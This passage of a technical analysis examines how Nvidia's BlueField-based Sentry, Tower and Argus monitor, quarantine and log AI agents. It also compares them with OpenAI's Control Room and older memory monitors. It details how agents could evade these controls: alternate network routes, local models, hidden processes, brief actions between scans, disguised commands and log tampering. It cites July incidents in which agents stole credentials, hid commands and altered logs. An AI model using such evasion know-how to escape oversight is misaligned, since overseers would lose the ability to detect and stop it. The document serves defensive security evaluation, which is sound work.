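The agent's traffic could also leave through the ConnectX-9 cards. Nvidia addresses this with a design called Astra, which connects each ConnectX-9 directly to the BlueField-4. Nvidia says the BlueField card can then configure and monitor the other cards without relying on the host's CPU. Astra is intended for data centres that rent whole servers to customers, who might otherwise tamper with the network settings. BlueField can therefore forbid a connection over a ConnectX-9, but data on a permitted connection would probably bypass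 Tower, because controlling a card's settings is different from reading its traffic. An operator who wants Tower to inspect every prompt should use those settings to keep model traffic off the ConnectX-9 cards.

A network card from another manufacturer would not take its settings from BlueField. The operator could remove that card, or configure the company's model servers to accept requests only from Tower. For a model from an outside provider, the operator could store the access key on the BlueField card, so that a request by any other route would arrive without a valid key. An agent that had stolen a different key could still reach the model by another route, and agents did collect credentials in the July incidents.

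Some ways around Tower need no second card. An agent might have permission to use an internal service that calls a model, and could pass its questions through that service. It might also run a small model on its own host. According to WWT, the Vera CPU has a memory bandwidth of up to 1.2 TB per second, so a model that reads 20 GB for each token could produce at most 60 tokens a second, which is fast enough to be useful. The agent would first have to download the model through Tower, and a 20 GB download should be easy to detect or forbid. A model of that size would also be much less capable than the best ones.

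### When the provider hides the reasoning

Tower cannot always inspect a model's reasoning, even when all of the agent's traffic passes through it. Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. A company that runs an open model on its own hardware can have the server return this reasoning, and Tower can then inspect it. Several commercial providers keep the raw reasoning on their own systems and return a summary, or an encrypted block that only the provider can open. Ending the TLS connection does not decrypt this block, because the provider encrypted it separately. Tower can still inspect the prompt, the final reply and the tool calls, and measure how long the model took.

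Providers also offer tools that run on their own servers, such as web search. The model can call one and use the result before any reply reaches the card. The prompt usually lists the tools the model may use, so a rule in Tower could refuse prompts that enable these server-side tools.

Nvidia's principle is that agents should have more authority when their reasoning is more visible. A company that followed this strictly would give the least freedom to agents whose reasoning is hidden, including many of the most capable. Alternatively, the provider could monitor the reasoning while the customer monitors the actions. That fits Nvidia's principle of shared responsibility, but the customer then has to trust a monitor it cannot inspect. Customers who cannot read the reasoning themselves could lose a significant safeguard, since OpenAI counts reading it among its most promising remedies for incidents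 like those of July.

### Harm through permitted requests

Better wiring and full access to the agent's reasoning would not stop it from misusing requests that the rules allow. The sales agent is allowed to fetch up to 50 customer records at a time, so it could copy all 40,000 with 800 permitted requests, without using the banned export tool.

The company could limit how many records an agent may read in a day. Open Policy Agent evaluates one request at a time, so another program would have to keep the count and supply it. A limit on each agent could still miss an attack spread across many agents. If 700 agents, roughly the number that joined the July attack, divided the customer list among themselves, each would need only one or two requests. A limit on the whole database would catch them, but it might also interrupt legitimate work on a busy day.

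Some harmful requests are normal in number and size. An agent with permission to correct customers' addresses could change a single address to send an expensive order to a thief. Apart from the new address, the request would look like any other correction.

Keeping credentials away from the agent does not solve this either. Avlasov and Hughberg recommend that the proxy attach a user's credentials to each request, so that the agent never holds them. They claim that this completely removes the risk of a compromised agent leaking or misusing the credentials. It does prevent the agent from leaking them, but a compromised agent can still send a harmful request within the user's permissions, and the proxy will attach the credentials to it.

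Nvidia tries to address this by combining behaviour models with runtime context. If an agent normally looks up a dozen customers a day, a behaviour model might well flag it for paging through the customer list 800 times in a row. The model would be much less likely to catch the altered address, or an agent that copied the list slowly over several months. Nvidia claims that Sentry "validates that an agent operates according to its designed intent", but software can't directly observe what the designers intended. It can compare the agent with its past behaviour or with a written description of its job, but both may leave out the relevant case.

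Runtime context helps with the narrower problem of unapproved software. If an intruder's script sends a permitted request, Sentry may detect that the script is not part of the approved software and refuse the request. This check does not help when the approved harness carries out an instruction from a misled model, because all the software on the host is what the company installed.

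## How Sentry inspects the memory of the agent's computer

DOCA Argus reads the host's memory from the BlueField card to identify which programs the host is running. DOCA Tower cannot identify them from traffic alone, because a request for 20 customer records may look the same whether the company's harness or an intruder's script sent it. Argus installs no software on the host. It reads selected parts of memory, uses them to rebuild lists of processes, containers and network connections, and checks those lists against the operator's rules.

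### From raw bytes to a list of processes

Argus relies on direct memory access (DMA), which lets a device read or write a computer's memory without going through the processor. Ordinary network cards use DMA to deliver packets. According to WWT, Argus uses DMA to read the kernel's records over PCIe, which connects the card to the host.

The card receives only bytes, which makes the memory hard to interpret. Linux keeps a record of each process, with its number, name, owner and the addresses of further records, but nothing in memory marks where one field ends and the next begins. Programs on the host avoid this problem by asking the kernel for a list of processes. Researchers use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between the bytes an outside monitor can read and the objects the operating system works with, such as processes and files.

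To interpret the memory it reads, the card needs the exact layout of the kernel's records, which can change from one version to the next. Suppose one version of Linux stores the process number 1,200 bytes into the record and the next stores it 1,264 bytes in. A monitor still using the old layout would report part of a different field as the process number.

Nvidia's *DOCA Argus Service Guide* explains how Argus chooses a layout and what it does with the results. The steps in between presumably follow the usual method of memory forensics:

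1. Argus identifies the host's kernel version and loads a matching memory map, which gives the location and layout of the kernel's main records.
2. It translates addresses. Kernel records refer to one another by virtual addresses, but the card needs physical ones. The tables for converting them are also in the host's memory, so the card reads those first.
3. It finds the first process record and follows the addresses from one record to the next until it has the whole list.
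4. From each process it follows other addresses to the open files, loaded libraries and network connections, and to the details that link the process to a container.
5. A policy engine discards routine activity. It reports the rest as events, which are for information, or as alerts, which someone should investigate.

Argus normally generates the memory map automatically. If that fails, an administrator has to install debugging packages on the host, run a tool there and copy the results to the card. An intruder who already controlled the host could then supply a false map, so it would be safer to generate the map on a clean machine with the same kernel.

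Argus also depends on the host's settings, although an earlier Nvidia manual described it as needing no configuration there. The current guide tells administrators to switch the host's IOMMU, the hardware that limits which parts of memory a device can reach, to "passthrough" mode and restart the machine, unless that mode is already on. An intruder who controls the kernel might therefore be able to stop the card from reading the host's memory. Argus reports its own failures, and a cautious operator would treat a sudden loss of readings as a sign of attack. The card also cannot read memory that the processor has encrypted.

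Argus supports only Linux hosts, although the wider reference architecture also covers Windows. Nvidia has tested it with only one family of virtual-machine software, KVM. It works with Kata Containers, which run each container inside its own small virtual machine, only if the operator has enabled support for Nvidia's cards. The last two limits matter because many operators use virtual machines to contain agents.

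### False records in a compromised kernel

The kernel writes the records that Argus reads, and an intruder who controls the kernel can change them, although Nvidia's post on DOCA security calls host memory "the authoritative source of truth for system activity". One well-known trick removes a process from the main list but leaves it in the separate queue the kernel uses to share out processor time. The process keeps running, but a monitor that reads only the main list will miss it.

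Argus has a high-severity alert for hidden processes, but the guide does not explain how it detects them. Forensic tools usually compare several kernel records that should match. An intruder would have to falsify all of them consistently, without crashing the machine, to defeat that comparison. This is possible, but much harder than evading a monitor on the host, which an intruder could switch off.

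Chevalier, Villatel and colleagues (2018) took a different approach to the semantic gap to protect firmware, the low-level software that starts a computer. They modified the code on the main processor so that it sent information about its behaviour to a monitor on an isolated co-processor. This leaves the monitor less to reconstruct, but it requires modifying the monitored software. OpenShell's reports could help Sentry in a similar way as long as the host hasn't been compromised.

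### Checks on containers, programs and components

According to Nvidia, Sentry's rules can use container hashes, process integrity and approved software bills of materials. A hash is a value computed from a file's contents that changes if even one byte of the file changes.

A container starts from an image, a package that holds a program and the files it needs. The container hash identifies that image, so a rule can require the company's approved build of its sales agent. Files can change after a container starts, so Argus also compares each running program and library with the version in the original image. It can also check where a program was stored and the arguments it started with.

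A software bill of materials is a list of the components in a piece of software. Companies often use one to check whether a newly discovered flaw affects them. Argus uses a simpler version that lists the fingerprints of approved programs and libraries. An approved component may still have a flaw. Every update also changes the fingerprints, so the operator has to revise the list with each release to avoid false alarms.

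The table describes some of the alerts in Nvidia's guide. The last column gives plausible harmless causes, which do not come from Nvidia.

| Alert | Severity | Trigger | Possible harmless cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign Binary Executed | High | A program was missing from the original image or differs from the original | The agent installs or compiles a tool |
| Binary Executed Not as Intended | High | An original program ran from an unexpected place or with unexpected arguments | The agent runs Python on a script it has just written |
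| Reverse Shell Detected | High | A process takes its input from a remote connection | An engineer uses a remote debugging tool |
| Executable Permissions Added | Medium | A region of memory has become executable | A JavaScript engine compiles code as it runs |
| TCP Connection Excessive Data | Low | A connection has carried more data than a set limit | The agent downloads a large dataset |

Nvidia reasons that containers started from the same image should behave consistently and predictably. That assumption fits a program that does the same job all day, such as a server that runs a model, better than it fits agents, which often install packages and write new code. In July, OpenAI's agents had permission to install packages, and each new package could have triggered alerts about foreign programs or libraries. An operator could limit agents to tools already in the image, which would make the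 alerts much more useful but the agents less capable.

When Nvidia introduced Argus in 2025, it claimed that the software eliminated false positives and reported only "real, validated threats", but it gave no error rate. The claim was about known types of attacker and about containers such as Nvidia's own packaged models, so it is weak evidence of how often Argus would wrongly flag an agent.

### A permitted request from an unapproved program

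Suppose an intruder has escaped from the sales agent's sandbox and placed a small compiled program, *report-sync*, on the host. The program uses the agent's stored identity to call *search_customers* with a limit of 20 rows. The sender, destination, tool and row limit all satisfy the company's rule, so Tower would allow the request if it checked only the traffic.

Argus can supply what Tower is missing. It finds the record for *report-sync*, computes the program's fingerprint and sees that it is not on the approved list. It also finds that this process owns the connection from port 51544 on the host to the database. Tower has just received a request from the same port, so Sentry can match the two. The company's rule might then be:

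```
allow a request if
    sender, destination, tool and row limit are permitted
    container image   is  the approved sales-agent build
    sending program   is  on the approved list
```

The last condition fails, so Sentry refuses the request. Giving *report-sync* the name of an approved program would not help the intruder, because the fingerprint would still be wrong.

Nvidia describes a similar combination for files. When a program tries to open a file on network storage, DOCA Vault uses information from Argus to identify the process making the request, then checks whether that process may read or write the file.

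Matching a request to a program is harder when OpenShell is working normally, because the agent's requests go through OpenShell's supervisor, which opens its own connection to the outside. The kernel records that connection as belonging to the supervisor, an approved program, regardless of which process in the sandbox made the original request. Sentry would also have to trace the local connection between that process and the supervisor, or rely on the supervisor to identify the process.

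Another problem is that a program can send a request before Argus detects it. The delay between scans is adjustable, but if it is half a second and *report-sync* sends its request within 30 milliseconds of starting, Argus may have no record of the program when the request arrives. Sentry could hold any request from an unknown process until the next scan, which would add a quarter of a second on average. That delay seems acceptable if it applies only to the first request on each new connection. Sentry could instead let the request through and investigate afterwards, but the 20 records would already have been sent.

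A careful intruder would avoid *report-sync* and run a script in the Python interpreter that came with the container. The fields in Argus's integrity reports describe files in ELF, the format Linux uses for compiled programs. A Python script is not an ELF file, so the fingerprint would be that of the approved interpreter. The unexpected script might show up in the interpreter's arguments, but agents run new scripts so often that an operator may well have turned that alert off.

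### Copilot, a memory monitor from 2004

Nvidia has not published detection tests for Argus. The closest earlier system with measured results is described in *Copilot* (Petroni, Fraser and colleagues, 2004). Its monitor ran on a plug-in card with its own Arm-based processor and used DMA to read the memory of a Linux computer. The card sent its reports to a laptop over a separate cable, so the reports did not depend on the host. If they stopped, the laptop could alert an administrator.

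Copilot looked for rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's presence after a break-in. Many rootkits change the kernel. For example, a rootkit may overwrite an address in the system call table, which the kernel uses to find the code for each service a program requests. The kernel then runs the intruder's code instead of its own. While the host was in a good state, Copilot recorded fingerprints of the kernel's code, the code of loaded kernel modules and the system call table. It recalculated them every 30 seconds and reported any difference. A person had to decide whether the cause was an attack or a legitimate change, such as a new driver.

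Petroni and colleagues tested 12 publicly available rootkits, and Copilot detected each one within 30 seconds of installation. Six were complete enough to be useful to a real attacker, and the others each demonstrated a single technique. Because Copilot checked for changes to the kernel rather than signs of particular rootkits, it could also have detected new ones that worked the same way.

In a test with a web server on the host and 90 simulated clients, checks every 30 seconds reduced the server's throughput by 0.84%, checks every 5 seconds by 3.8%, and continuous checking by 13.5%. The card competed with the host's processor for access to memory, and probably with the host's network card for the shared PCI connection.

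The overhead should be far lower on current hardware. If Argus read 100 MB of memory every second, it would use less than 0.01% of the Vera CPU's maximum memory bandwidth. Nvidia's claim that Argus does not slow the host is therefore plausible, although Nvidia gives no measurement to support it.

Copilot's detection results are harder to apply to Argus, because Copilot checked parts of the kernel that should almost never change, whereas Argus mainly reads lists of processes, files and connections that change all the time. Petroni and colleagues warned that such lists would be hard for a card to read. Unlike a program on the host, a card cannot lock a list while reading it, so it may read the list when the kernel is halfway through updating it. The researchers suggested rereading records that seldom change, but thought this was unlikely to work for the process table. Argus can read much faster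 than Copilot could, which should make the problem less frequent without removing it.

Argus also seems to lack Copilot's main check, since Nvidia's guide lists no alert for changes to the kernel's code or the system call table. Argus does report each new kernel module, which is how 11 of the 12 rootkits entered the kernel, but as an informational event, not an alert. This gap is surprising because Argus is meant to keep working after an agent has taken over the kernel. An operator could write a rule that treats any unexpected module as an attack. Another Nvidia library for BlueField, DOCA App Shield, could help with some of the rest. A sample program for it records fingerprints of a chosen process's unwritable memory and, according to Nvidia, rechecks them at regular intervals. A company could use it to detect changes to the code of the harness or the supervisor, though not of the kernel.

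### Why brief changes can escape

A monitor that reads memory at intervals can miss anything that begins and ends between two readings. Petroni and colleagues recognised that a rootkit might change the kernel and repair it before Copilot's next check, so they proposed randomising the intervals to make them unpredictable. This helps against a rootkit that times its changes, but a very brief change is still likely to be missed by chance.

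*Vigilare* (Moon, Lee and colleagues, 2012) proposed watching the traffic between the processor and memory instead. Its monitor uses a circuit attached to the bus, the shared connection that carries this traffic, to detect every attempt to write to a protected part of the kernel. A small separate computer then checks whether the write is an attack.

*Hardware Techniques against Memory Corruption Attacks* (Moon, 2017) describes the tests in full. The team built Vigilare for a simple computer with about 1 MB of protected kernel memory, and built a second monitor that took periodic snapshots, as Copilot does. They then wrote a rootkit that altered the system call table for a set time, between 10 milliseconds and one second, and then restored it. They ran 500 of these attacks and counted how many each monitor caught.

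Vigilare detected all of the attacks, with no noticeable slowdown. The Copilot-style monitor detected about half of the attacks that lasted 500 milliseconds when it took one snapshot per second, and no more than 5% of those that lasted less than 50 milliseconds. When it took a snapshot every 50 milliseconds, it detected every attack that lasted longer than 50 milliseconds, but it slowed the host's memory by 17.5% on average.

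These results match a simple calculation. If an attack starts at a random moment and is shorter than the interval between readings, then

*chance of detection = duration of the attack ÷ interval between readings*

A monitor that reads memory once a second therefore has a 5% chance of detecting a 50-millisecond attack. Over 20 independent attacks of that length, its chance of detecting at least one rises to about 64%, so it is much better at catching a long campaign than a single quick theft.

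The calculation applies to Argus too. Nvidia describes its monitoring as real-time, but the guide includes a setting, in milliseconds, for the delay between scans, which implies that Argus takes readings at intervals. Current hardware should allow much shorter intervals than were possible with the 2012 monitor. Some short programs would still finish between scans, and agents start many of them, such as commands that list a directory, which take a few milliseconds.

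Some traces of a program stay in memory after it exits. Argus reports commands typed into *bash*, the most common Linux shell, apparently by reading the history that *bash* keeps in memory. It also raises an alert if someone clears or disables that history. By default, however, *bash* keeps a history only when a person is using it interactively, so a harness that starts *bash* to run one command would normally leave none.

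Argus could not adopt Vigilare's method because a BlueField card connects through PCIe and has no access to the traffic between the processor and its memory. A processor maker would have to build a monitor like Vigilare into the machine. Vigilare itself was most reliable for memory that should never change, where every write is suspicious. One of its prototypes failed to detect a rootkit that altered only data the kernel changes in normal use, and Moon acknowledges that an attack can remain in the processor's cache without appearing on the bus.

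### The figure of "up to 1,000x"

Nvidia claims that Argus detects threats up to 1,000 times faster than rival products, but describes those rivals differently each time. At the 2025 launch they were "existing agentless solutions". In the 2026 post on DOCA security they were "software-only agentless approaches", and in that year's storage announcement, which GamesBeat carried, they were "existing agentless runtime solutions". Nvidia doesn't name a rival product, specify the attack used for the comparison or give a time in seconds in any of these descriptions. StorageReview's *NVIDIA DOCA Argus Enhances AI Security with Real-Time Threat Detection* attributes the figure to Nvidia and adds no test of its own.

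The monitor's actual speed depends heavily on the baseline, which isn't given. Some agentless security products copy a server's disk and scan the copy about once a day. A monitor 1,000 times faster would take about 86 seconds, which is slower than Copilot was in 2004. It would take 3.6 seconds if the baseline were a product that scans every hour, and a millisecond if the baseline were one that takes a second. The words "up to" also mean the figure is a best case.

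All of Nvidia's versions of the claim leave out security programs that run on the host. These programs can have the kernel notify them as soon as a process starts, so they may well detect an ordinary attack sooner than Argus. The claim also does not cover Argus's main advantage, which is that an intruder cannot easily disable it.

Nvidia kept the same multiple when it moved to the much faster BlueField-4, so the figure may be general marketing rather than a new test result. A useful test, like those for Copilot and Vigilare, would run a published set of attacks of different lengths and measure what share Argus caught at each scan interval, how long it took to catch them, and how many false alarms it raised during normal agent work.

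### A program's identity and an agent's purpose

Even if Sentry read the kernel's records perfectly, they would mostly show what a program is and what it has accessed. They could look the same whether the agent was repairing the sales report or following an attacker's hidden instruction.

Knowing exactly which program is running makes it much easier to predict what most software will do, but an agent's behaviour depends much more on text. The same harness, with the same fingerprint, can fix a report or attack a server depending on its prompt. An intruder could therefore change what an agent does by altering the instructions that the harness holds in memory, without touching its code or changing any of the fingerprints.

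The prompt is in the host's memory before the harness sends it, so a card with DMA could in principle read it there. But another version of Nvidia's *DOCA Argus Service Guide* describes Argus as extracting information "only from kernel structures", and presents this limit as a privacy protection. Sentry can get most prompts more easily from Tower.

The command line, the text that starts a program and tells it what to do, is the closest thing to a purpose that Argus records. A command that copies a customer file to an outside address shows fairly clearly what is happening, but not whether a person asked for it. Command lines can also contain passwords and customers' names, so Argus's reports may be more sensitive than Nvidia's assurances about privacy suggest.

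Command lines could be especially useful for checking an agent's account of its own actions. During the July incidents, some agents found a way to appear to run one command while running another. Tower can read the command that the model requested, and Argus can read which programs then started on the host. If the model asked to list a directory and the host started a network scanner, the mismatch would be a strong reason to stop the agent, whatever its motive. The comparison would fail if the network scanner started and finished between two Argus scans, or if it overwrote its own command line, which Linux allows.

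## How Sentry stops an agent and records its activity

A mismatch between what the model requested and what the host is running gives Sentry a reason to act. Suppose the sales agent's model asks for a list of files, and Argus then finds a network scanner running in the agent's container. Nvidia's descriptions of the separate parts suggest the following sequence:

1. Argus finds that the scanner was missing from the container's original image and raises an alert.
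2. Sentry matches the container to the agent's network traffic, which identifies the requests it would have to stop.
3. A written rule, or an AI model that analyses the evidence, determines the response.
4. The card cuts the agent off by refusing its requests or dropping its packets.
5. Sentry records the alert, the decision and the action, and can pass them to the company's security staff.

### What a quarantine cuts

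According to Mascellino, Nvidia says Sentry can "quarantine or stop" an agent. That wording could mean that Sentry cuts the agent's access to the model, cuts all its network connections, or ends the process on the host.

Nvidia has described tools for cutting connections. Tower can block the agent's prompts, which stops it getting decisions from its model. In its post on DOCA security, Nvidia says developers can use the DOCA Flow library to turn a BlueField card into a firewall that tracks connections and blocks unauthorised ones, even when the traffic is encrypted. DOCA Vault can block attempts to open files on network storage. Lockwood notes that Vault works only with files and does not support S3, a widely used protocol for storing data as objects. If the company kept its customer exports in S3 storage, it would have to block access with Tower or Flow.

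Ending a process is harder from the card. Nvidia describes Argus as reading memory, and writing to the kernel's memory to remove a process could crash the server. Sentry could instead send OpenShell's gateway a request to shut down the sandbox, but an intruder who controlled the host could ignore it. A Sentry quarantine therefore probably cuts the agent off from the network but leaves its program running.

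A script that the agent started before it was isolated could go on deleting local files. But isolation preserves evidence, because Argus can keep reading the memory of an isolated process, whereas ending the process would release that memory for other uses. Isolation is also easier to undo, since the harness still has its record of the work and can resend its last prompt when the connection returns.

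Each card probably serves many agents, given how many a rack of Vera CPUs can run. To isolate one agent, Sentry has to distinguish its traffic from that of the other agents, which it can do reliably only while the host's kernel keeps the sandboxes separate. An agent that controls the kernel could send requests under another agent's identity. The safe response would then be to isolate the whole server, including agents that had done nothing wrong.

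### Who sets the trigger and who can lift the quarantine

The company operating the card normally sets the trigger by writing rules for Tower and choosing limits for Argus. Nvidia also describes a more automated arrangement in which BlueField sends security data to GPU systems, where an AI model analyses it, and the results can change the policies on the card. The post does not specify whether a person approves these changes. A cautious operator would limit what the analysis may change, much as OpenShell's ceiling limits what a policy may permit.

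The Slack-based human review that Nvidia has publicised covers requests to OpenShell for more permissions, not Sentry quarantines. If a quarantine takes effect within milliseconds, a person could review it only afterwards. Neither Mascellino nor Pogorelec describes how a person would lift a quarantine or who would have the authority to do so. A company should settle both questions with its supplier before it turns on automatic quarantine.

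Lifting a quarantine takes more than reopening the connection. If Sentry interrupted the sales agent after it had corrected 300 of 500 addresses, someone would have to correct the remaining 200 or undo the first 300. The agent's credentials might also have leaked before the quarantine. If so, the company should replace them before the agent resumes work.

### What "in milliseconds" can prevent

The phrase "in milliseconds" could mean two milliseconds or several hundred. The AI-generated summary of Nvidia's October post on the reference architecture says Sentry can quarantine agents "within milliseconds when policy violations are detected". If the summary is accurate, that figure excludes the time Sentry takes to detect the violation.

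An agent could send out sensitive data before even a fast quarantine takes effect. A password or access key fits easily into 1 KB, or 8,000 bits, which a 1 Gb/s link carries in about 8 microseconds. A quarantine that took effect after 10 milliseconds would be more than 1,000 times too slow to stop it. At BlueField-4's full speed of 800 Gb/s, a link carries 1 GB in 10 milliseconds.

The company's customer list would take longer to send than the password. If each of the 40,000 records takes up 500 bytes, the list is 20 MB and takes 160 milliseconds to send over a 1 Gb/s link. A quarantine 10 milliseconds after the transfer began would save most of the list, but about 2,500 records would already have gone. If Argus needed half a second to notice the program sending the records, the whole list would have left before the quarantine began. Real transfers often start more slowly, because a new internet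 connection typically sends only about 15 KB before it waits for a reply. This helps to protect the list but not the password, which fits in the first 15 KB.

Sentry can therefore prevent a leak only by blocking the request inline, before any of it leaves the card. A quarantine afterwards limits further damage, which can still be very valuable because an agent usually needs many steps to do serious harm, and each step may take several seconds while the model writes its reply. For example, an agent that has stolen a password still has to use it. If Sentry cuts off the model before the next prompt, it makes little difference whether the cut took 5 milliseconds or 500.

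### OpenAI's 35-second halt

*Control Room* describes OpenAI's own system for stopping agents. The system tracks every research job that uses a model, including agent training and testing, and stops a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report on the announcement, describes a monitoring model that examines the reasoning and actions of the model being trained. Depending on the risk, the monitor raises an alert or pauses the job by sending the job's identification number to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request if it does not. The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache, a temporary store of earlier permission checks, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate it.

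The two figures seem to measure different things, so they don't show that Sentry is thousands of times faster. OpenAI's 35 seconds is an upper limit on the time from an order to the end of all model output for a job, which may involve many agents on many machines. Nvidia's milliseconds seem to describe how quickly one card can isolate an agent after detecting a violation. Neither figure includes the time it takes to notice the problem, which was far longer in July. The takeover of Hugging Face's clusters took just under 13 hours, and 35 seconds is less than 0.1% of that.

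Control Room has an advantage over Sentry because OpenAI runs the models and can refuse a stopped job's requests there, whichever network route they took. Sentry relies on its card being on the only route. A company that uses an outside provider's model cannot install its own check at the model, although it could ask the provider to cancel the agent's access key.

OpenAI also designed Control Room to stop model output if Control Room itself fails, and 凤凰网 reports that output also stops if someone switches it off or tampers with it. An agent would gain nothing by attacking it, but a fault could halt all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs at once.

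Some of OpenAI's triggers are simple. Its research jobs aren't supposed to have internet access, so a monitor automatically stops a job if it detects that the model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Business agents usually need some outside access, which makes violations harder to define and false alarms more likely.

### False alarms when harm is rare

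Suppose a company's agents make one million requests a day, of which ten are harmful. A detector catches 90% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. These numbers are invented, but a detector with those rates would be quite good. Each day it would correctly stop nine requests and wrongly stop about 1,000, so fewer than 1% of its stops would be correct. This happens because harmful requests are rare, and even a tiny error rate produces many errors across a million harmless requests.

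Even a false-alarm rate of 0.1% becomes a problem on long tasks. If a detector checks an agent once per step and its errors are independent, an innocent agent has an 18% chance of at least one false alarm over 200 steps. Automatic quarantine at every alarm would wrongly stop nearly a fifth of such tasks partway.

The operator can raise the detector's threshold for acting, which reduces false alarms but misses more harm, as in these invented settings for the same million requests:

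| Setting | Harmful requests stopped | Harmless requests stopped | Share of stops that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 9 of 10 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Medium | 7 of 10 | 100 | 6.5% |
| Strict | 5 of 10 | 10 | 33% |

The best threshold depends on the response, because blocking one request may delay an agent by a few seconds, while a quarantine can ruin hours of work. A company might record a slightly unusual request, block a clearly suspicious one, withdraw the agent's permission to change data after several such requests, and quarantine the agent only on strong evidence, such as an unapproved program scanning the network.

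Human reviewers can correct many of the mistakes, but they are slow and expensive. At the sensitive setting, they would receive an alert about every 86 seconds. If each alert took five minutes to check, the company would need four reviewers on duty around the clock. After hundreds of false alarms, they might well dismiss a real one.

A second automatic check could make reviewing alerts manageable. If it forwarded 95% of the correct alerts and only 2% of the false ones, reviewers would see about 29 alerts a day, of which eight or nine would be real. Reviewing them would take less than two and a half hours. The second check has to use different evidence from the first, because a harmless prompt that confuses one text classifier may confuse another. Sentry is well suited to this because Tower monitors the traffic and Argus monitors the programs.

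The company also has to choose what happens while an alert waits for a person to review it. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, OpenAI halts a flagged process unless staff can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert was false. This prevents an overworked team from letting a dangerous job run indefinitely. But an agent can take 180 ten-second steps in 30 minutes, so for the most serious alerts it would be safer to pause the agent first and investigate afterwards.

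An attacker could also exploit automatic quarantine. Anyone who can put suspicious text into a document that the sales agent reads might be able to trigger an alarm and shut the agent down. The graded approach reduces this risk too, because text alone would not trigger a quarantine.

### How tamper-evident records work

Investigators reviewing a quarantine need to know what the agent did beforehand, but in July some agents altered the logs they could reach. Sentry keeps its records on the card instead. According to the AI-generated summary of Nvidia's launch post, Sentry links an agent's interactions, the policy decisions about them and its access to tools in a single activity record. According to the summary of Nvidia's October post on Sentry, the card also preserves "tamper-evident records" for later investigation.

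Neither summary explains how Nvidia makes the records tamper-evident. The usual method is a hash chain, in which each entry includes a fingerprint of the one before it. For the sales agent, the chain might look like this:

```
entry 1   search_customers, allowed    previous: none   fingerprint: A
entry 2   export_customers, refused    previous: A      fingerprint: B
entry 3   agent quarantined            previous: B      fingerprint: C

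the card signs C
```

If an intruder changes "refused" to "allowed" in entry 2, that entry's fingerprint is no longer B and does not match the value in entry 3. The intruder could also update the value in entry 3, but that entry's fingerprint would then differ from C, which the card has signed with a key that the host cannot use. An investigator can detect the change by recalculating the chain and checking the signature.

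The chain exposes changes to the records but cannot prevent someone from destroying them. A deletion at the end of the chain can also go undetected. If an intruder deletes entry 3 and still has an older signature for B, the first two entries form a valid chain with no sign of the quarantine. The card can guard against this by regularly sending its latest signed fingerprint to another machine. These copies also help if an intruder takes over the card and its signing key, because a rewritten chain would not match them.

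A valid signature on an entry proves only what crossed the card. A compromised host may have sent false results, so an investigator would also have to compare the entry with Argus's readings.

Storage limits how much detail the card can keep. At 1 KB per entry, a million requests a day would produce 1 GB of records, which is easy to store. Keeping the full text of each prompt as well, at 400 KB per prompt, would take another 400 GB a day. Sentry could instead store the text elsewhere and keep only a fingerprint of each prompt, which an investigator could use to check whether anyone had altered the text. Nvidia's summaries do not specify which parts of a prompt Sentry keeps or for how long. Those choices affect privacy as well as storage, since prompts may contain customer records.

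### Links to outside security tools

Most large companies already collect security logs from laptops, servers and login systems in a SIEM (security information and event management) system, where staff can search them together. Argus can send its events and alerts to a SIEM through Fluent Bit and Vector, two standard log-forwarding programs, according to Nvidia's post on DOCA security. Argus is the most mature part of Sentry. Nvidia's *RDG for DPF Zero Trust (DPF-ZT) with Argus DPU service* (2026), a deployment guide from January, already covered installing it on BlueField-3 cards.

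Customers of Palo Alto Networks, a US security company, can use Argus data in its Cortex XSIAM product after downloading a content pack from the company's marketplace, according to its announcement, *Reinventing Security for the Agentic NVIDIA AI Factory* (2026). The company says the combination can detect "kernel-level rootkits". This is plausible for many rootkits, despite the gap in Argus's alerts for changes to the kernel's code. Palo Alto Networks also runs its AI firewall directly on BlueField cards. As of the June announcement, its inline protection on BlueField-4 was still planned.

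CrowdStrike's integration was only a plan at that time. CrowdStrike (2026) wrote that it "will integrate" Argus data into its Falcon Next-Gen SIEM, and included a disclaimer that unreleased features might change or never appear. It argues that an anomaly on the card may look minor on its own but become strong evidence when it coincides with, for example, a suspicious login. This applies the same principle as the second check on false alarms, but uses evidence from outside the server.

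These links could also carry commands back to the card. CrowdStrike sells software that starts automatic responses to alerts, and the storage company VAST has outlined a design that connects CrowdStrike's platform to policies enforced on BlueField-4. Lockwood, who helped create the design, describes it as a way to make policies respond to changes in agents' behaviour. An alert from a laptop or a login system could then trigger the isolation of an agent in the data centre. The response time would depend on how quickly the data reached the outside system and how long the analysis took, so Nvidia's figure of milliseconds would not apply.

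## How the BlueField card is protected and who controls it

A quarantine order can be relied on only if the card that carries it out is secure. BlueField-4 is in effect a second computer inside the server, with its own processor cores and memory, and up to 512 GB of built-in storage according to Nvidia's June 2026 datasheet. Canonical supports its Ubuntu Linux operating system on the card. Because the card runs its own software, an agent that controls the host's kernel still has no program running on BlueField-4. To interfere with Sentry, it would have to replace the card's software, exploit a flaw in it, or obtain the credentials of someone who may change it.

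### Startup checks, operating modes and the management port

The card checks its software each time it starts. A small piece of code that the manufacturer fixed in the chip verifies the digital signature on the next piece of software before running it, and each piece then verifies the one after. This is secure boot. The datasheet confirms it for BlueField-4, along with these related protections:

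- Secure firmware updates, which apply a similar check when someone installs new low-level software.
- Flash encryption, which stops a person who removes the storage chip from reading it.
- Attestation through an industry standard called SPDM.

According to a footnote, the datasheet describes what the hardware can do, and the DOCA release notes show which features are available. Buyers should therefore check the release notes for the version they plan to install.

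A valid signature shows that software is genuine, but genuine software can be outdated or lack Sentry. An operator also needs attestation to catch both problems.

The card's operating mode determines how much access the host keeps. BlueField-3 can run as an ordinary network card that takes its settings from the host, which leaves a monitor like Sentry unprotected. In DPU mode, the card's own cores control the traffic, but the host's administrator may still be able to install new system software on the card through a service channel. Zero-trust mode closes that channel and blocks other privileged access from the host. Nvidia wrote its January guide to installing Argus on BlueField-3 for a zero-trust deployment.

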